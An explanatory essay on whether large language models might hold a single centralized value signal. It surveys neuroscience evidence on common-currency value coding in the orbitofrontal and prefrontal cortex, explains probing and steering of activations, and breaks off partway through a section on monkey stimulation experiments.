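# Should interpretability expect a centralized value representation inside large models?

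## What a centralized value representation would be

The common-currency hypothesis in neuroscience holds that a brain chooses between unlike things, such as food and money, by scoring each on a single internal scale of worth and taking the one with the higher score. Critics hold that brains mostly compare options one feature at a time, or follow simpler rules, and seldom compute a total value for an option. The same question arises for large language models, which reliably pick some tasks and outcomes over others. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, want to know whether one internal quantity underlies those choices or many separate ones do.

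### Two ways to choose a snack

Suppose someone is choosing between two snacks, and a point of taste matters as much as a point of health. Snack A scores 6 for taste and 2 for health, while snack B scores 3 for taste and 4 for health. One system adds up each snack's scores, gets 8 for A and 7 for B, and chooses A. Another system compares the snacks on taste, where A is 3 points ahead, and then on health, where A is 2 points behind. It also chooses A, because the lead is larger than the deficit, but it never computes an overall value for either snack.

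Watching more choices would not distinguish the two systems, because they do the same arithmetic in a different order and so agree on every pair of snacks. Piantadosi and Hayden (2015), in *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice*, proved this for a large class of two-option choices. Whenever an option's worth is a sum of separate contributions from its attributes, a rule that only compares options one attribute at a time makes the same choices as one that calculates each option's worth. Their rule for gambles looks even less like a calculation of worth. It finds the attribute on which the gambles differ most, relative to the average, and takes whichever gamble is better on it. Between an 80% chance of $5 and a 50% chance of $6, the chances differ by 46% of their average and the prizes by 18%, so the rule takes the first gamble. That gamble also has the higher expected payoff ($4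 against $3), and they proved that the rule always agrees with choosing by expected payoff. The neuroscientist Camillo Padoa-Schioppa objected, in *Commentary: Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice* (2015), that such a rule has nothing to compare when the options are apple juice and orange juice, since neither flavour is larger than the other.

In *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, Sripada (2026) argues that the first kind of system explains much of human choice. On this view, a common currency is a single continuous dimension that represents magnitudes, so a ranking that records only that A beats B, and not by how much, does not qualify. The brain may value taste and health separately at first, as long as it then adds those values into an overall value for each option.

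*The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (Hayden and Niv, 2021) accepts that a brain can compute such values when it has to, but denies that it normally does. Someone choosing between an orange and a car doesn't need to put a value on either, because thirst or the need to travel decides the choice. Many experiments on human choice also fit simple rules, such as comparing options on one attribute and moving to the next only if the first doesn't decide the choice. Neuroscientists do find activity that tracks value, most often in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) and ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), overlapping regions at the underside and lower middle of the frontal lobes. But *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* points out that such correlations can appear even when the chooser doesn't compare the options on a single scale.

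Part of this dispute is about words. The system that compares attributes still has to weigh a 3-point lead in taste against a 2-point deficit in health, which takes some common unit. Sripada counts such models in favour of a common currency because they add up value across attributes. Piantadosi and Hayden describe the scale on which their rule compares attributes as abstract and unitless, and so not a scale of worth. Someone who can look inside the system can ask the narrower question of whether the 8 and the 7 exist anywhere in it.

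Mistakes can also help tell the systems apart. In *Multiattribute Decision-making in Macaques Relies on Direct Attribute Comparisons*, Perkins, Gillis and Rich (2024) had two monkeys choose between drinks that differed in sweetness and probability of delivery. Each drink was represented by two bars, one for each attribute, and a bar's colour showed whether bigger meant better or worse. The monkeys chose less accurately when the two sweetness bars, or the two probability bars, followed opposite rules. Their accuracy did not fall in this way when the two bars for a single drink followed opposite rules, although calculating that drink's total value would require translating between them. They also looked more often between the same attribute of different drinks than between the two attributes of one drink. Perkins and colleagues concluded that the monkeys relied at least partly on direct comparison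 of attributes. That leaves room for a hybrid, in which a brain compares attributes and totals at the same time.

### Three things called value

The word "value" has at least three meanings in this literature, and a signal for one can pass for a signal for another.

Value most often means how desirable an option is. Stott and Redish (2015), in *Representations of Value in the Brain*, define it as an integration of the factors that make a reward attractive or unattractive, including its size, probability, delay, and the effort it requires. Subjective value is how much an option is worth to a particular chooser. Researchers infer it from choices, ratings, or the amount of money a person bids.

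Economists have a closely related notion, utility, which is a number assigned to each option so that options chosen more often get higher numbers. No such numbers fit a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Where utilities can be assigned, they describe behaviour. Economists have long compared decision-makers to a billiards player who makes excellent shots as if he fully understood geometry, though he knows none. Sripada therefore separates formal value, which summarizes preferences, from mechanistic value, a quantity inside the chooser that produces them. Interpretability researchers already compute formal value. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) offered language models two tasks at a time and fitted one utility per task to the resulting choices. Utilities fitted this way do not yet reveal the mechanism behind the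 choices.

Value can also mean how well things are going. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, the value function is the reward expected from the present state onward. Suppose someone is walking to buy snack A from a shop that has a one-in-four chance of being open. The snack is worth 8 throughout, but the walk is worth 2 until the walker sees lights in the shop window, when its value jumps to 8. A signal that jumped at that moment would be tracking expected reward, but an investigator could mistake it for a change in how much the walker likes the snack. Hayden and Niv explicitly set this quantity aside and argue only about the worth of single items.

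Finally, there are moral or personal values, such as honesty or respect for tradition. Brosch and Sander (2013), in *Neurocognitive mechanisms underlying value-based decision-making*, call these core values, meaning stable beliefs about what is desirable that guide conduct across many situations. They suggest that core values help determine how much economic value a person gives to particular options, so that someone who prizes benevolence finds a donation more rewarding. But a representation of a principle is different from a representation of an option's worth. A network might represent that a statement is honest without favouring honest statements. Gilg and colleagues illustrate the general point with ice cream. A system may represent it as cold, which is a description, or as good, which is an evaluation, and only the evaluation bears on what the system prefers.

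Pleasure is another concept related to value. In *Do bots feel bad?*, Williams (2026) argues that current experiments on language models do not adequately separate valence, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant a state is, from preferences and value judgments.

### Reading and changing a network's activations

As a network processes an input, each layer computes a list of numbers called its activations. In current language models, this list contains several thousand numbers for each word or word fragment.

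A direction assigns a fixed weight to each number in that list. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a score, called a projection. For example, with two numbers instead of thousands, the activations (5, 10) and the direction (0.6, 0.8) give 5 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.8 = 11. Much of the field assumes that meaningful features of an input or of behaviour correspond to directions. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) presents this assumption as the linear representation hypothesis.

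A linear probe is a weighted sum of a network's activations. Researchers fit the weights so that the sum predicts something they already know, such as the utility of a task, and then test the probe on tasks they didn't use for fitting. Accurate predictions on those tasks show that the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it.

In steering, researchers add a multiple of a direction to the activations and check whether behaviour changes. Adding 5 times the direction above turns (5, 10) into (8, 14) and raises the score from 11 to 16. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models the effect on a network's preferences as roughly proportional to the multiple at first, then failing as larger multiples move the activations out of their normal range.

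Researchers can remove the direction and check whether the behaviour persists. For example, subtracting 11 times the direction from (5, 10) leaves (−1.6, 1.2), which scores 0. They can also silence chosen neurons. According to *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026), if a single direction reliably governs a behaviour, adding it should strengthen the behaviour and removing it should suppress it.

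The best direction for reading a quantity from a model's activations may not be the best one for changing it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the two for truthfulness and sentiment in three language models. They held constant how much each intervention disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated text, so that a direction couldn't score better just by being more disruptive. The best probe and the best steering direction differed in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. For example, suppose one activation carries worth plus some noise, and a second carries the same noise alone. Subtracting the second from the first gives the cleanest reading, but raising the worth changes only the first. Monitoring a value signal and editing it may therefore require different directions, even if the network has only one such signal.

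### Four properties

Here, a value representation counts as centralized if it has all four of these properties, each a matter of degree: generality, concentration, invariance and dependence.

Generality means that the signal measures many kinds of good on one scale, so responding to both food and money is not enough. As Brosch and Sander explain, if a region holds a common currency, two different objects that evoke equal activity should be equally desirable. By the same test, a direction in a network should give equal scores to a coding task and a poem that the model likes equally well. Partial cases are common. *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards* distinguishes neurons that encode one attribute from those that combine some attributes and those that combine all of them into a value.

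A signal is concentrated if it sits in few places, but what counts as a place depends on the tool used to look for it. A direction can draw a little on every neuron in a layer and still be read or edited as one thing, so a signal may look scattered to someone recording single neurons and compact to someone fitting a probe.

A value representation can be general without being concentrated. Hayden and Niv describe how a swarm of bees picks a site for its hive. Sites differ on about 20 dimensions, and each scout checks only three or four of them, badly. Scouts that like a site recruit others to support it, and this competition continues until one site wins. The growing support for a site reflects many of its qualities, but no single bee represents the total. A neuron that responds only to sweetness would be concentrated but not general.

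A signal has invariance if it stays the same when only irrelevant things change, such as the wording of an offer, the order of the options or what else is available. Neuroscientists call the last of these menu invariance, and *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* links it to consistent preferences. If snack A is worth 8, its value signal should be 8 whether it sits next to snack B, worth 7, or snack C, worth 11. A signal for A's advantage over the other snack is not invariant, because it would be +1 beside B and −3 beside C. Such a signal could cover every kind of good, sit in a single neuron and drive every choice, but it would still not represent what A is worth. A detector for the printed price might be unaffected by wording and position, yet have no bearing on choice. Hunger ought to change the worth of a snack, so a signal that stayed the same regardless of hunger would be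 tracking the snack's identity rather than its value.

Dependence means that choices rely on the signal. A signal can track worth without affecting choices, just as a speedometer tracks a car's speed without affecting it. This can happen because many other things vary with worth. O'Doherty, in *The problem with value*, lists attention, the identity of the outcome and preparations for movement among them. Removing the signal is the direct test of dependence, but it can mislead in both directions. If a network holds two copies of a signal, deleting either one may leave its choices intact. Deleting whatever lets a model read the labels on the snacks would ruin its choices, even though that machinery does not represent worth. Steering is weaker evidence of dependence, since a strong push may produce behaviour through a route that the network does not ordinarily use.

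### Monitoring and editing

If a language model had a signal with all four properties, developers could monitor it while the model worked to see how much the model favoured one outcome over another, even on subjects nobody had thought to test. They could also try to correct a bad preference by changing only that signal. Gilg and colleagues suggest that probes fitted to utilities could efficiently measure how models value tasks and outcomes, to the extent that the probes generalize.

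With many local signals, developers would have to find each one, and any they missed would still affect choices. A monitor built on the wrong assumption that value is centralized could also falsely reassure them. In the snack example, a probe on the taste comparison would read +3 and correctly predict the choice of A. If snack B's health score then rose from 4 to 6, the chooser would switch to B, but the probe would still read +3.

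## Brain recordings and imaging that track value

### Monkeys choosing between juices

Because monkeys cannot rate a drink, experimenters infer its value from how much of another drink the monkeys will give up for it. Suppose a monkey chooses one drop of grape juice over two drops of apple juice, chooses four drops of apple juice over one of grape, and takes each about half the time when offered three drops of apple juice or one of grape. One drop of grape juice is then worth three drops of apple juice to this monkey, and an experimenter can express the value of every offer in drops of apple juice. *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) describes this method, which assumes that doubling the amount of juice doubles its value.

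The exchange rate makes it possible to tell whether a neuron tracks value or volume. If three drops of apple juice are worth one drop of grape, a neuron that tracks value would respond equally to both, while one that tracks volume would respond more to the apple juice.

Padoa-Schioppa, working in John Assad's laboratory, recorded from single neurons in the central part of the OFC while monkeys made choices like these, and found three kinds of neuron. Offer value cells track the value of one particular juice on offer, chosen value cells track the value of whichever juice the monkey takes, and chosen juice cells signal only which juice that is. Suppose one drop of grape juice is worth three drops of apple to the monkey, and it takes one drop of grape over two of apple. An apple offer value cell then signals 2, a grape offer value cell and a chosen value cell both signal 3, and a chosen juice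 cell signals grape. According to Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, these three variables explained the recordings better than many others, including the sum of the two values and the difference between them. The firing did not depend on whether a juice appeared on the left or the right, or on which way the monkey had to move its eyes to get it.

Of these cells, only the chosen value cells put both juices on one scale. An apple offer value cell tracks only apple juice, and for a single juice, value is hard to distinguish from amount. But *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, which reports that weak electrical stimulation of the OFC disrupts the comparison of values, classes offer values as the input to the decision and chosen value as part of the output. So in the best-known evidence for a common currency, the cells that put both juices on one scale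 describe an option the monkey has already picked, while the choice draws on cells that each track a single juice.

Padoa-Schioppa and Cai review later experiments in which the activity of OFC neurons depended on the amount of juice, its probability, the delay before it arrived and the effort it required. Amount and delay changed firing in opposite directions, as expected if both contribute to a single measure of value. In another experiment, male monkeys gave up some juice to look at pictures of females' hindquarters, and OFC neurons tracked the value implied by that trade.

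Neurons that code chosen value are a minority in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC). In *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, researchers tested 424 OFC neurons while monkeys chose between bundles, each containing some of two drinks. The task changed the activity of 272 neurons, and 98 of those (36%, or 23% of all the neurons tested) coded chosen value, some by firing more as value rose and others by firing less. The experiment also checked whether the signal followed changes in the monkeys' tastes. Wolfram Schultz's *Orbitofrontal cortex neurons* explains that as a monkey keeps drinking blackcurrant and grape juice, it gives up less and less blackcurrant juice for the same amount of grape juice, so grape juice has lost relative value. The neurons' responses shifted to match. Satiety altered the responses of 82 of the 98 chosen value neurons, although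 the drinks had not changed.

### Food, money and gambles in the scanner

Most human evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures the changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity in small blocks of the brain called voxels. The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls warns in *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* (2021) that each measurement averages over tens of thousands of neurons. But researchers can offer people in a scanner many more kinds of goods than they can offer a monkey.

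In *Evidence for a Common Representation of Decision Values for Dissimilar Goods*, researchers scanned people making real purchasing decisions about food, other consumer goods and monetary gambles. Activity in one area of the vmPFC rose with the worth of all three. In *Overlapping Responses for the Expectation of Juice and Money Rewards*, people expected to win or lose money, or to taste pleasant apple juice or an unpleasant salty flavour, and the areas of vmPFC that tracked the two kinds of reward overlapped only partly. Responses to money and juice also overlapped in the right anterior insula, a fold of cortex further to the side, but activity there fell as the expected reward rose.

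Single experiments like these usually involve few people, so several groups have pooled them. Levy and Glimcher (2012) found that the locations reported for several kinds of value overlapped, but they looked only in the vmPFC and neighbouring areas. *The valuation system* (Bartra, McGuire and Kable, 2013) covered the whole brain and combined 206 fMRI studies, with 3,857 participants in total. Activity in the vmPFC and the ventral striatum, a structure deep in the brain, mostly rose with subjective value. This held for money and for primary rewards such as food and drink, and both when people faced a decision and when they received an outcome.

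A brain region that responds strongly to winning $10, weakly to winning nothing, and strongly to losing $10 is tracking how much an outcome stands out (its salience), not how good it is. Experiments that offer only rewards cannot be used to separate the two, because salience and value then rise together. In the anterior insula and several other regions, Bartra and colleagues found that some studies reported activity rising with value and others reported it falling. They suggest that these regions respond to salience or arousal.

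Their method also limits what "the same region" can mean, because they counted a study as agreeing with a location if it reported a peak within 10 millimetres. An area that size could contain separate neurons for the value of food and the value of money that never share a signal.

Researchers can get finer detail from patterns across voxels by fitting a classifier to one kind of good and testing it on another. If one voxel responds to the value of food and another to the value of money, an equal increase in the value of either good raises their average equally, so the average looks like a common currency. But a classifier trained to tell more valuable food from less valuable food would rely on the first voxel and fail on money.

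When researchers applied this test to 13 people bidding for food, money and small consumer goods, they found both shared and category-specific value codes. In the medial prefrontal cortex, a classifier trained on any one category could distinguish high-value from low-value items in the other two. Lower down, in the medial OFC, value patterns did not carry over between food and consumer goods. The food patterns were strongest towards the back of this area and the consumer-good patterns towards the front. The researchers found no comparable code specific to money.

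Shuster and Levy (2018), in *Common Sense in Choice*, applied a similar test to sight and hearing. They scanned 26 people who chose between a sure 10 shekels and a lottery that they either read or heard. They calculated each lottery's value to a person from the prize, the chance of winning and the person's attitude to risk. A classifier trained on the lotteries people read could decode the value of those they heard, and vice versa. The front of the vmPFC tracked value in both formats. The visual and auditory cortices also carried value signals, but each only for its own sense.

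Dang, Antono and colleagues (2024), in *Modality-specific and modality-general representations of subjective value in frontal cortex*, also found separate codes in the frontal cortex. Their 20 participants chose between tones, coloured checkerboards or one of each, and learned from feedback which option was currently rewarded. The values of tones and checkerboards were represented in the same part of the vmPFC, but about 2 centimetres apart in the left OFC. Classifiers trained to decode value in one sense also worked for the other in the vmPFC, but not in the OFC.

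However, the separation within the OFC is modest. The area identified with tones responded slightly more to the value of tones than to that of checkerboards (0.57 against 0.47), and the area identified with checkerboards showed the reverse (0.60 against 0.50). The crossover was statistically significant, but neither difference was significant alone. Both experiments also used only money as the reward, so a signal that carries over from sight to hearing is evidence of invariance to format, but not evidence that the signal covers many kinds of good.

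### A common scale that keeps identity

According to Rolls, OFC neurons represent reward value on a continuous scale, but each is tuned differently. One neuron responded to the thickness of a liquid but not its taste, while another responded to thickness, some tastes and capsaicin, the hot ingredient in chilli. Together, many such neurons can represent both exactly what is in the mouth and how rewarding it is.

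The best evidence comes from feeding a monkey one food until it refuses more. Taste neurons in the OFC then stop responding to that food, but still respond to others. Rolls discovered this effect while recording from a neuron in the hypothalamus, which receives signals from the OFC. The monkey had eaten its fill of something sweet, and the neuron had stopped responding. When Rolls offered a peanut, the neuron responded strongly, and the monkey ate the peanut.

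Such neurons could put rewards on a common scale without converting them into a common currency. Money is a currency partly because a dollar bill carries no trace of what its owner sold to get it. If the OFC recorded only a value of 8 for both glucose and a banana, it could not lower the right value after a meal of glucose, so it also needs to record which food each value belongs to.

Many neurons in the OFC carry information about a reward's identity. *Absence of Spatial Tuning in the Orbitofrontal Cortex* reports recordings from the same location that Padoa-Schioppa recorded from, in which 65% of neurons in one monkey and 54% in another distinguished between juice flavours. A neuron's response could depend on both flavour and value, but a study that looks only for correlations with value will describe such a neuron as a value cell.

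### Other quantities that rise with value

Hayden and Niv, who doubt that the brain computes economic value by default, think this happens on a large scale. By their strict standard, a value signal must use a common-currency scale and must not change with the other options available.

When an experiment has few options, a neuron that responds only to their identity can appear to encode value. If a neuron responds to A, B and C at three different rates for reasons unrelated to value, those rates can fall in six orders. One order matches the monkey's preferences and another reverses them, so a third of such neurons will seem to rise or fall steadily with value by chance. Hayden and Niv point out that some OFC neurons do increase their firing with value and others decrease it, while most show no relation to value. They raise the same concern about an experiment by Rich and Wallis, who used a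 classifier to tell from OFC activity which of four amounts of juice a picture signalled. The classifier may have distinguished the four outcomes without measuring how good they were.

Chance is a poorer explanation when experimenters vary the offers more. With four options, only one in twelve neurons with arbitrary responses would have firing rates that consistently rise or consistently fall with value, and that fraction shrinks as options are added. The juice experiments use many combinations of flavour and amount, and Padoa-Schioppa and Cai stress that firing changes linearly with value, which would not be expected of a neuron that merely labels outcomes.

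Attention is harder to rule out. People and monkeys look more at things they want, and looking can change how neurons respond. When researchers let monkeys look around freely, many OFC cells tracked where the monkeys were looking, and some responded more strongly to value when the monkeys looked near the picture that signalled it. Looking may also be a result of choosing. *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice* models people's gaze as moving to the chosen option after they commit to it but before they press the button. Any signal boosted by gaze would then be strongest for the chosen option, even if gaze played no part in the choice.

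Confidence can also be mistaken for value. Someone who chooses a snack worth 9 over one worth 2 will usually be surer of the choice than someone who takes a 5 over a 4. The first person's chosen snack is worth more too, so a brain area that tracked only confidence would appear to track chosen value.

Most experiments also ask people to pick what they like best. The more someone likes an option, the better it fits the goal of the task, so a brain signal that tracks one can be mistaken for a signal that tracks the other. Asking people to choose the snack they like least would separate the two. A value signal would then be low for a disliked snack, while a signal for how well it fits the goal would be high.

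Dang and colleagues ran a control task in which participants saw and heard the same options but followed instructions to keep or switch their previous choice, so reward history no longer mattered. The separate signals for tones and checkerboards in the OFC disappeared, which suggests that they did concern value. The shared area in the vmPFC remained active, and a direct comparison found no greater response there in the value task. Dang and colleagues conclude that this region represents the final choice, whether or not value informed it. So the area that looks most like a common currency for value may respond across tasks partly because every task ends in a choice. Rolls also assigns decisions about reward to the vmPFC, and the continuous scale of reward to the OFC.

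### Choosing without values

A deeper problem, according to Hayden and Niv, is that researchers infer value from choices, so anything that influences choices will correlate with value. Getting people to pay attention to an item or choose it can make them prefer it later, even though the item is no better. A neuron that follows the new preference might have been tracking preference rather than value all along. To identify a value neuron, a researcher would need a case in which value and preference differ, and a way to determine value without watching choices. Hayden and Niv compare this problem to the lack of an external reference frame in Einstein's theory of relativity.

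Hayden and Niv propose two tests for a value signal. If two pictures each promise 0.1 millilitres of juice, showing them together should produce about the same response as a single picture promising 0.2 millilitres. The combination must be new to the monkey, because otherwise the monkey could have learned what it brings. The response should also stay the same when the experimenter changes the monkey's preference without changing the reward. Hayden and Niv knew of no experiment that had run the test with sums, and they note that activity in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) does change when experimenters shift preferences in this way. The experiments with bundles of juice come close to the test with sums, because the neurons' responses reflect the combined worth of two drinks. But monkeys in recording experiments usually train for a long time beforehand, so they may have learned what each bundle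 is worth.

Hayden and Niv also describe how a brain could learn to choose well without assigning values to its options. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a set of tendencies to take particular actions. A learner can strengthen a tendency when an action goes better than expected and weaken it when the action goes worse. Suppose four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The learner may end up always choosing the third, with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0. This policy is optimal, but it doesn't show that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

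People sometimes choose as though they had learned in this way. Palminteri and colleagues had people learn which of two options brought rewards more often, and separately which of two others brought punishments less often. When participants later had to choose between the worse rewarding option and the better punishing one, they tended to choose the punishing one, although someone who had learned the options' values would have chosen the rewarding one. They seem to have learned to pick the better option in each original pair and avoid the worse one.

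This account still involves value. The learner must compare different kinds of rewards and drawbacks to judge whether an outcome was better than expected, and Hayden and Niv grant that reinforcement-learning models assume a common currency in that sense. They deny only that such rewards must be as consistent as economists expect and that each option must have a value at the moment of choice. A brain might therefore use a common currency when learning without computing a total value for each option when it chooses.

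### The case for explicit values

Padoa-Schioppa and Cai draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the recordings. They propose that the OFC's primary function is to compute the identity and subjective value of goods, and that it does so whenever a good matters to behaviour, even when there is no choice to make. They agree that value must be inferred from choices, so they ask for experiments in which an animal has to trade one quality against another, such as flavour against amount. If a signal matches the rate at which the animal trades flavour for amount, it is hard to explain as a measure of either one alone.

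Chosen value cells don't simply measure the amount of liquid, because their firing follows the monkey's exchange rate between the juices. That firing stays the same when the juices swap sides, which rules out a plan for a particular eye movement. These results don't rule out attention or confidence, which would also follow the exchange rate because both depend on what the monkey wants.

Choices that vary with how offers are presented could help separate value from preference. In *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices*, monkeys saw two juice offers either together or one after the other. When the offers came in sequence, the monkeys chose less accurately and were biased towards the second offer and towards the juice they generally preferred. These shifts could mean that the juices had no settled value. They could also occur while offer value cells kept responding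 to a juice in the same way, which would show value to be distinct from preference, as Hayden and Niv require. The study examined where in the OFC's cell groups the biases arise.

The mixture of cells that track offer values, chosen values and chosen juices can be interpreted in more than one way. These variables look like the stages of a calculation. However, *A neural network model for the orbitofrontal cortex and task space acquisition* describes a model network that was given the amount of each juice, and suggests that this network may explain the same mixture.

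### Generality, concentration and invariance

Of the properties that can be judged from recordings, generality has the most support. The studies that Padoa-Schioppa and Cai review found OFC activity related to value when people weighed money against food, delay or risk, and even when they weighed the number of lives at stake against the chance of saving them in hypothetical moral choices. But few studies test whether goods that a person likes equally produce equal activity. A classifier that separates good snacks from bad ones, and then good trinkets from bad ones, shows that value changes the pattern in a similar way for both, but not that a snack and a trinket worth €2 each would get the same score. Schultz's experiments with bundles come closer, because the neurons' activity tracked which bundles the monkeys liked equally, but those bundles contained only drinks.

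Studies of rats give reason to doubt that every brain combines the attributes of a reward into one value signal. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that some cells in the rat OFC responded to the quantity of food and others to the delay before it came. In *Lateral orbitofrontal neurons acquire responses to upshifted, downshifted, or blocked cues*, rats learned that one cue meant more reward, another less and a third no change. Individual neurons in the lateral OFC came to respond to only one of the three cues. Neurons carrying a general value signal would have responded to all three, by different amounts. Differences between species or tasks could explain the contrast with monkeys.

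Concentration scores lowest because, even within the frontal lobes, recordings and scans locate value in different places. In monkeys, neurons in the central orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) carry value, while scans of people tend to find it closer to the midline, in areas that have few connections with the central OFC. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai call this puzzling and suggest several partial explanations: the anatomy may not correspond across species, monkeys undergo long training, and fMRI picks up the central OFC poorly. Dang and colleagues also found activity that tracked value outside the frontal lobes, including in the visual and auditory cortex, the hippocampus and the caudate nucleus.

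How centralized value appears in the brain depends partly on which value signal one looks for. *Neuronal activity in dorsal anterior cingulate cortex during economic choices* compared that region with the OFC, using the same monkeys and the same task. A similar share of cells in each region responded to the task. Cells in both tracked the value of the chosen juice, and more of them did so late in the trial in the anterior cingulate. Only the OFC carried offer values that combined all the relevant attributes. The anterior cingulate carried a signal for the coming eye movement, which the OFC did not. *Neuronal activity in the gustatory cortex during economic choice* found signals for the value of the expected reward in the taste cortex, but no offer values. The expected-reward finding seems to conflict with Rolls's view that the taste cortex represents what a food is and not how rewarding it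 is. Nobody yet knows where the brain first computes offer values, but they seem to occur in fewer places than value signals in general.

Value cells in the monkey OFC encode an offer's value regardless of where the offer appears. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, found the same groups of cells in mice, but the values they encoded depended on the offer's position.

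Researchers disagree more about whether a neuron's response to a good depends on the alternatives. The Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) describes neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) that respond to a good in the same way whatever the alternative. In an earlier experiment by Tremblay and Schultz, however, neurons responded more strongly to a reward when the alternative was worse than when it was better. Hayden and Niv think that most findings resemble this one, and that the neurons encode the result of a comparison. In *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues (2019) showed monkeys two options in turn, and many neurons tracked the difference in value once the second appeared.

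Padoa-Schioppa and Cai explain the earlier result by range adaptation, in which neurons adjust their limited firing range to cover the values currently on offer. Suppose a neuron fires 5 times a second for an offer worth nothing and 25 times a second for the best offer available. If the best offer is worth 4, each unit of value adds 5 spikes a second, so an offer worth 4 produces 25. If the best offer is worth 10, each unit adds only 2 spikes a second, and the same offer produces 13. Full adaptation seems to take at least 10 to 20 trials, so a neuron's firing could be unaffected by the alternative on a single trial and still change its scale over a session.

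The cells' adaptation to the range of offers would distort choices if nothing corrected for it. If the range of apple juice amounts doubled and that of grape juice didn't, the apple cells would respond half as much to each drop, and the monkey would undervalue apple juice. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* found that changing the ranges did not change monkeys' preferences, and concluded that the decision circuit corrects for adaptation. The relative value a monkey places on the two juices is therefore more stable than the firing of the cells that appear to encode it, and someone reading those cells would need to know the recent range of offers to infer the value of a drop.

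## What happens to choice when value regions are disrupted

### What disruption can show

Recordings can show that a signal tracks value, but not that choices depend on it. To test whether they do, researchers change the activity and see whether the choices change.

If choices change, the most informative result is a monkey that still chooses carefully but accepts a different exchange rate between two juices.

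If choices stay the same after researchers try to silence a value region, the region may play no part in them, or other regions may take over, as a second copy of a signal can in a network. The attempt may also have failed, or the researchers may have tested too few choices to notice a small effect. A careful experiment can make these last two explanations unlikely, but its result still applies only to the task it used.

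### Rats choosing between food pellets

Geoffrey Schoenbaum's laboratory adapted the monkeys' juice task for rats. A rat held its nose in a port between two touchscreens, each showing a symbol. The symbol's shape indicated a flavour of food pellet, such as banana or bacon, and its number of segments indicated how many pellets were on offer. After a second, the rat could touch the screen showing the offer it wanted. The researchers varied the numbers of pellets to find the rat's exchange rate between the two flavours, which ranged from 1:1 to more than 8:1.

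In *Lateral orbitofrontal inactivation dissociates devaluation-sensitive behavior and economic choice*, Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2017) silenced the lateral OFC in rats. They used a virus to make neurons there produce a light-sensitive protein, then inhibited those neurons with green light from an implanted optical fibre. The rats chose between pellets as before, but they were impaired in a devaluation task. In such a task, an animal learns that a cue brings food, and the experimenters then make the food less appealing, for example by letting the animal eat its fill. A normal rat then responds less to the cue, but the rats with the lateral OFC silenced did not.

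In human brain scans, general value signals tend to appear nearer the midline, so the lateral OFC may have been the wrong place to look. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (Gardner, Conroy and colleagues, 2018) therefore repeated the experiment in the medial OFC of six rats. In half of the trials, the laser was on from the opening noise until the rat touched a screen. In control sessions, a blocked cable kept the light from reaching the brain.

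It wasn't obvious what a rat without a value signal would do. Gardner and colleagues put the question to several neuroeconomists and "never got a straight answer", so they worked out three possibilities themselves:

- If the rats chose at random, their choices would respond less sharply to the number of pellets.
- If they forgot what each flavour was worth but could still judge quantity, their exchange rates would move towards one to one.
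- If they lost the common scale for several foods, their exchange rates would stop agreeing with one another. A rat that trades one grape pellet for two bacon pellets, and one bacon pellet for 1.5 grain pellets, should trade one grape pellet for about three grain pellets.

None of these happened. Across 50 sessions, the average exchange rate was 1.65 whether the laser was on or off, and Gardner and colleagues calculate that they would have detected a change of about a tenth. In some sessions the rats liked the foods almost equally, so a shift towards one to one would be hard to see. Excluding those sessions, the average was 2.03 with the laser off and 2.04 with it on. The sharpness and consistency of the choices did not change either.

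The journal eLife first rejected the paper, mainly because a reviewer doubted that the silencing had worked. Neurons need weeks to produce enough of the protein, and from the manuscript, the choice tests appeared to begin two or three weeks after the injection. The team's two checks on the method came much later, when the protein would have had longer to build up. Gardner and colleagues replied that the two to three weeks covered only recovery from surgery. Testing began after seven or eight weeks and continued for another eight, and the laser had no effect early, midway or late in that period. The last choice sessions took place about a week before one of the checks.

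One check was a task in which each pellet required more lever presses than the one before. With the medial OFC silenced, the rats gave up sooner in seven of eight comparisons, although they ate just as much from a bowl. The other check, in brain slices from three rats, confirmed that light reduced the neurons' firing.

The reply answers the objection about timing, but the slices show only that light could inhibit these neurons, not how completely it silenced the region while a rat was choosing. Another reviewer pointed out that deciding whether a pellet is worth more lever presses also looks like an economic choice, and asked why the rats needed the medial OFC for that and not for choosing between flavours. Gardner and colleagues had no firm answer, but suggested that the increasingly scarce rewards might count as a new situation.

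### Electric current in the monkey OFC

Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices*, added activity to the OFC instead of removing it. The cells for different juices are mixed together there, so an electrode cannot stimulate the cells for grape juice without also stimulating those for apple juice.

They got around this by using range adaptation. Suppose grape juice ranges in value from 0 to 10 during a session and apple juice only from 0 to 4. The grape cells then add 2 spikes a second for each unit of value, and the apple cells add 5. A current that adds 2 spikes a second to every cell in effect adds 1 unit to the value of grape juice but only 0.4 to the value of apple juice. The current should therefore push the monkey towards the juice with the wider range, even though it affects both groups of cells equally.

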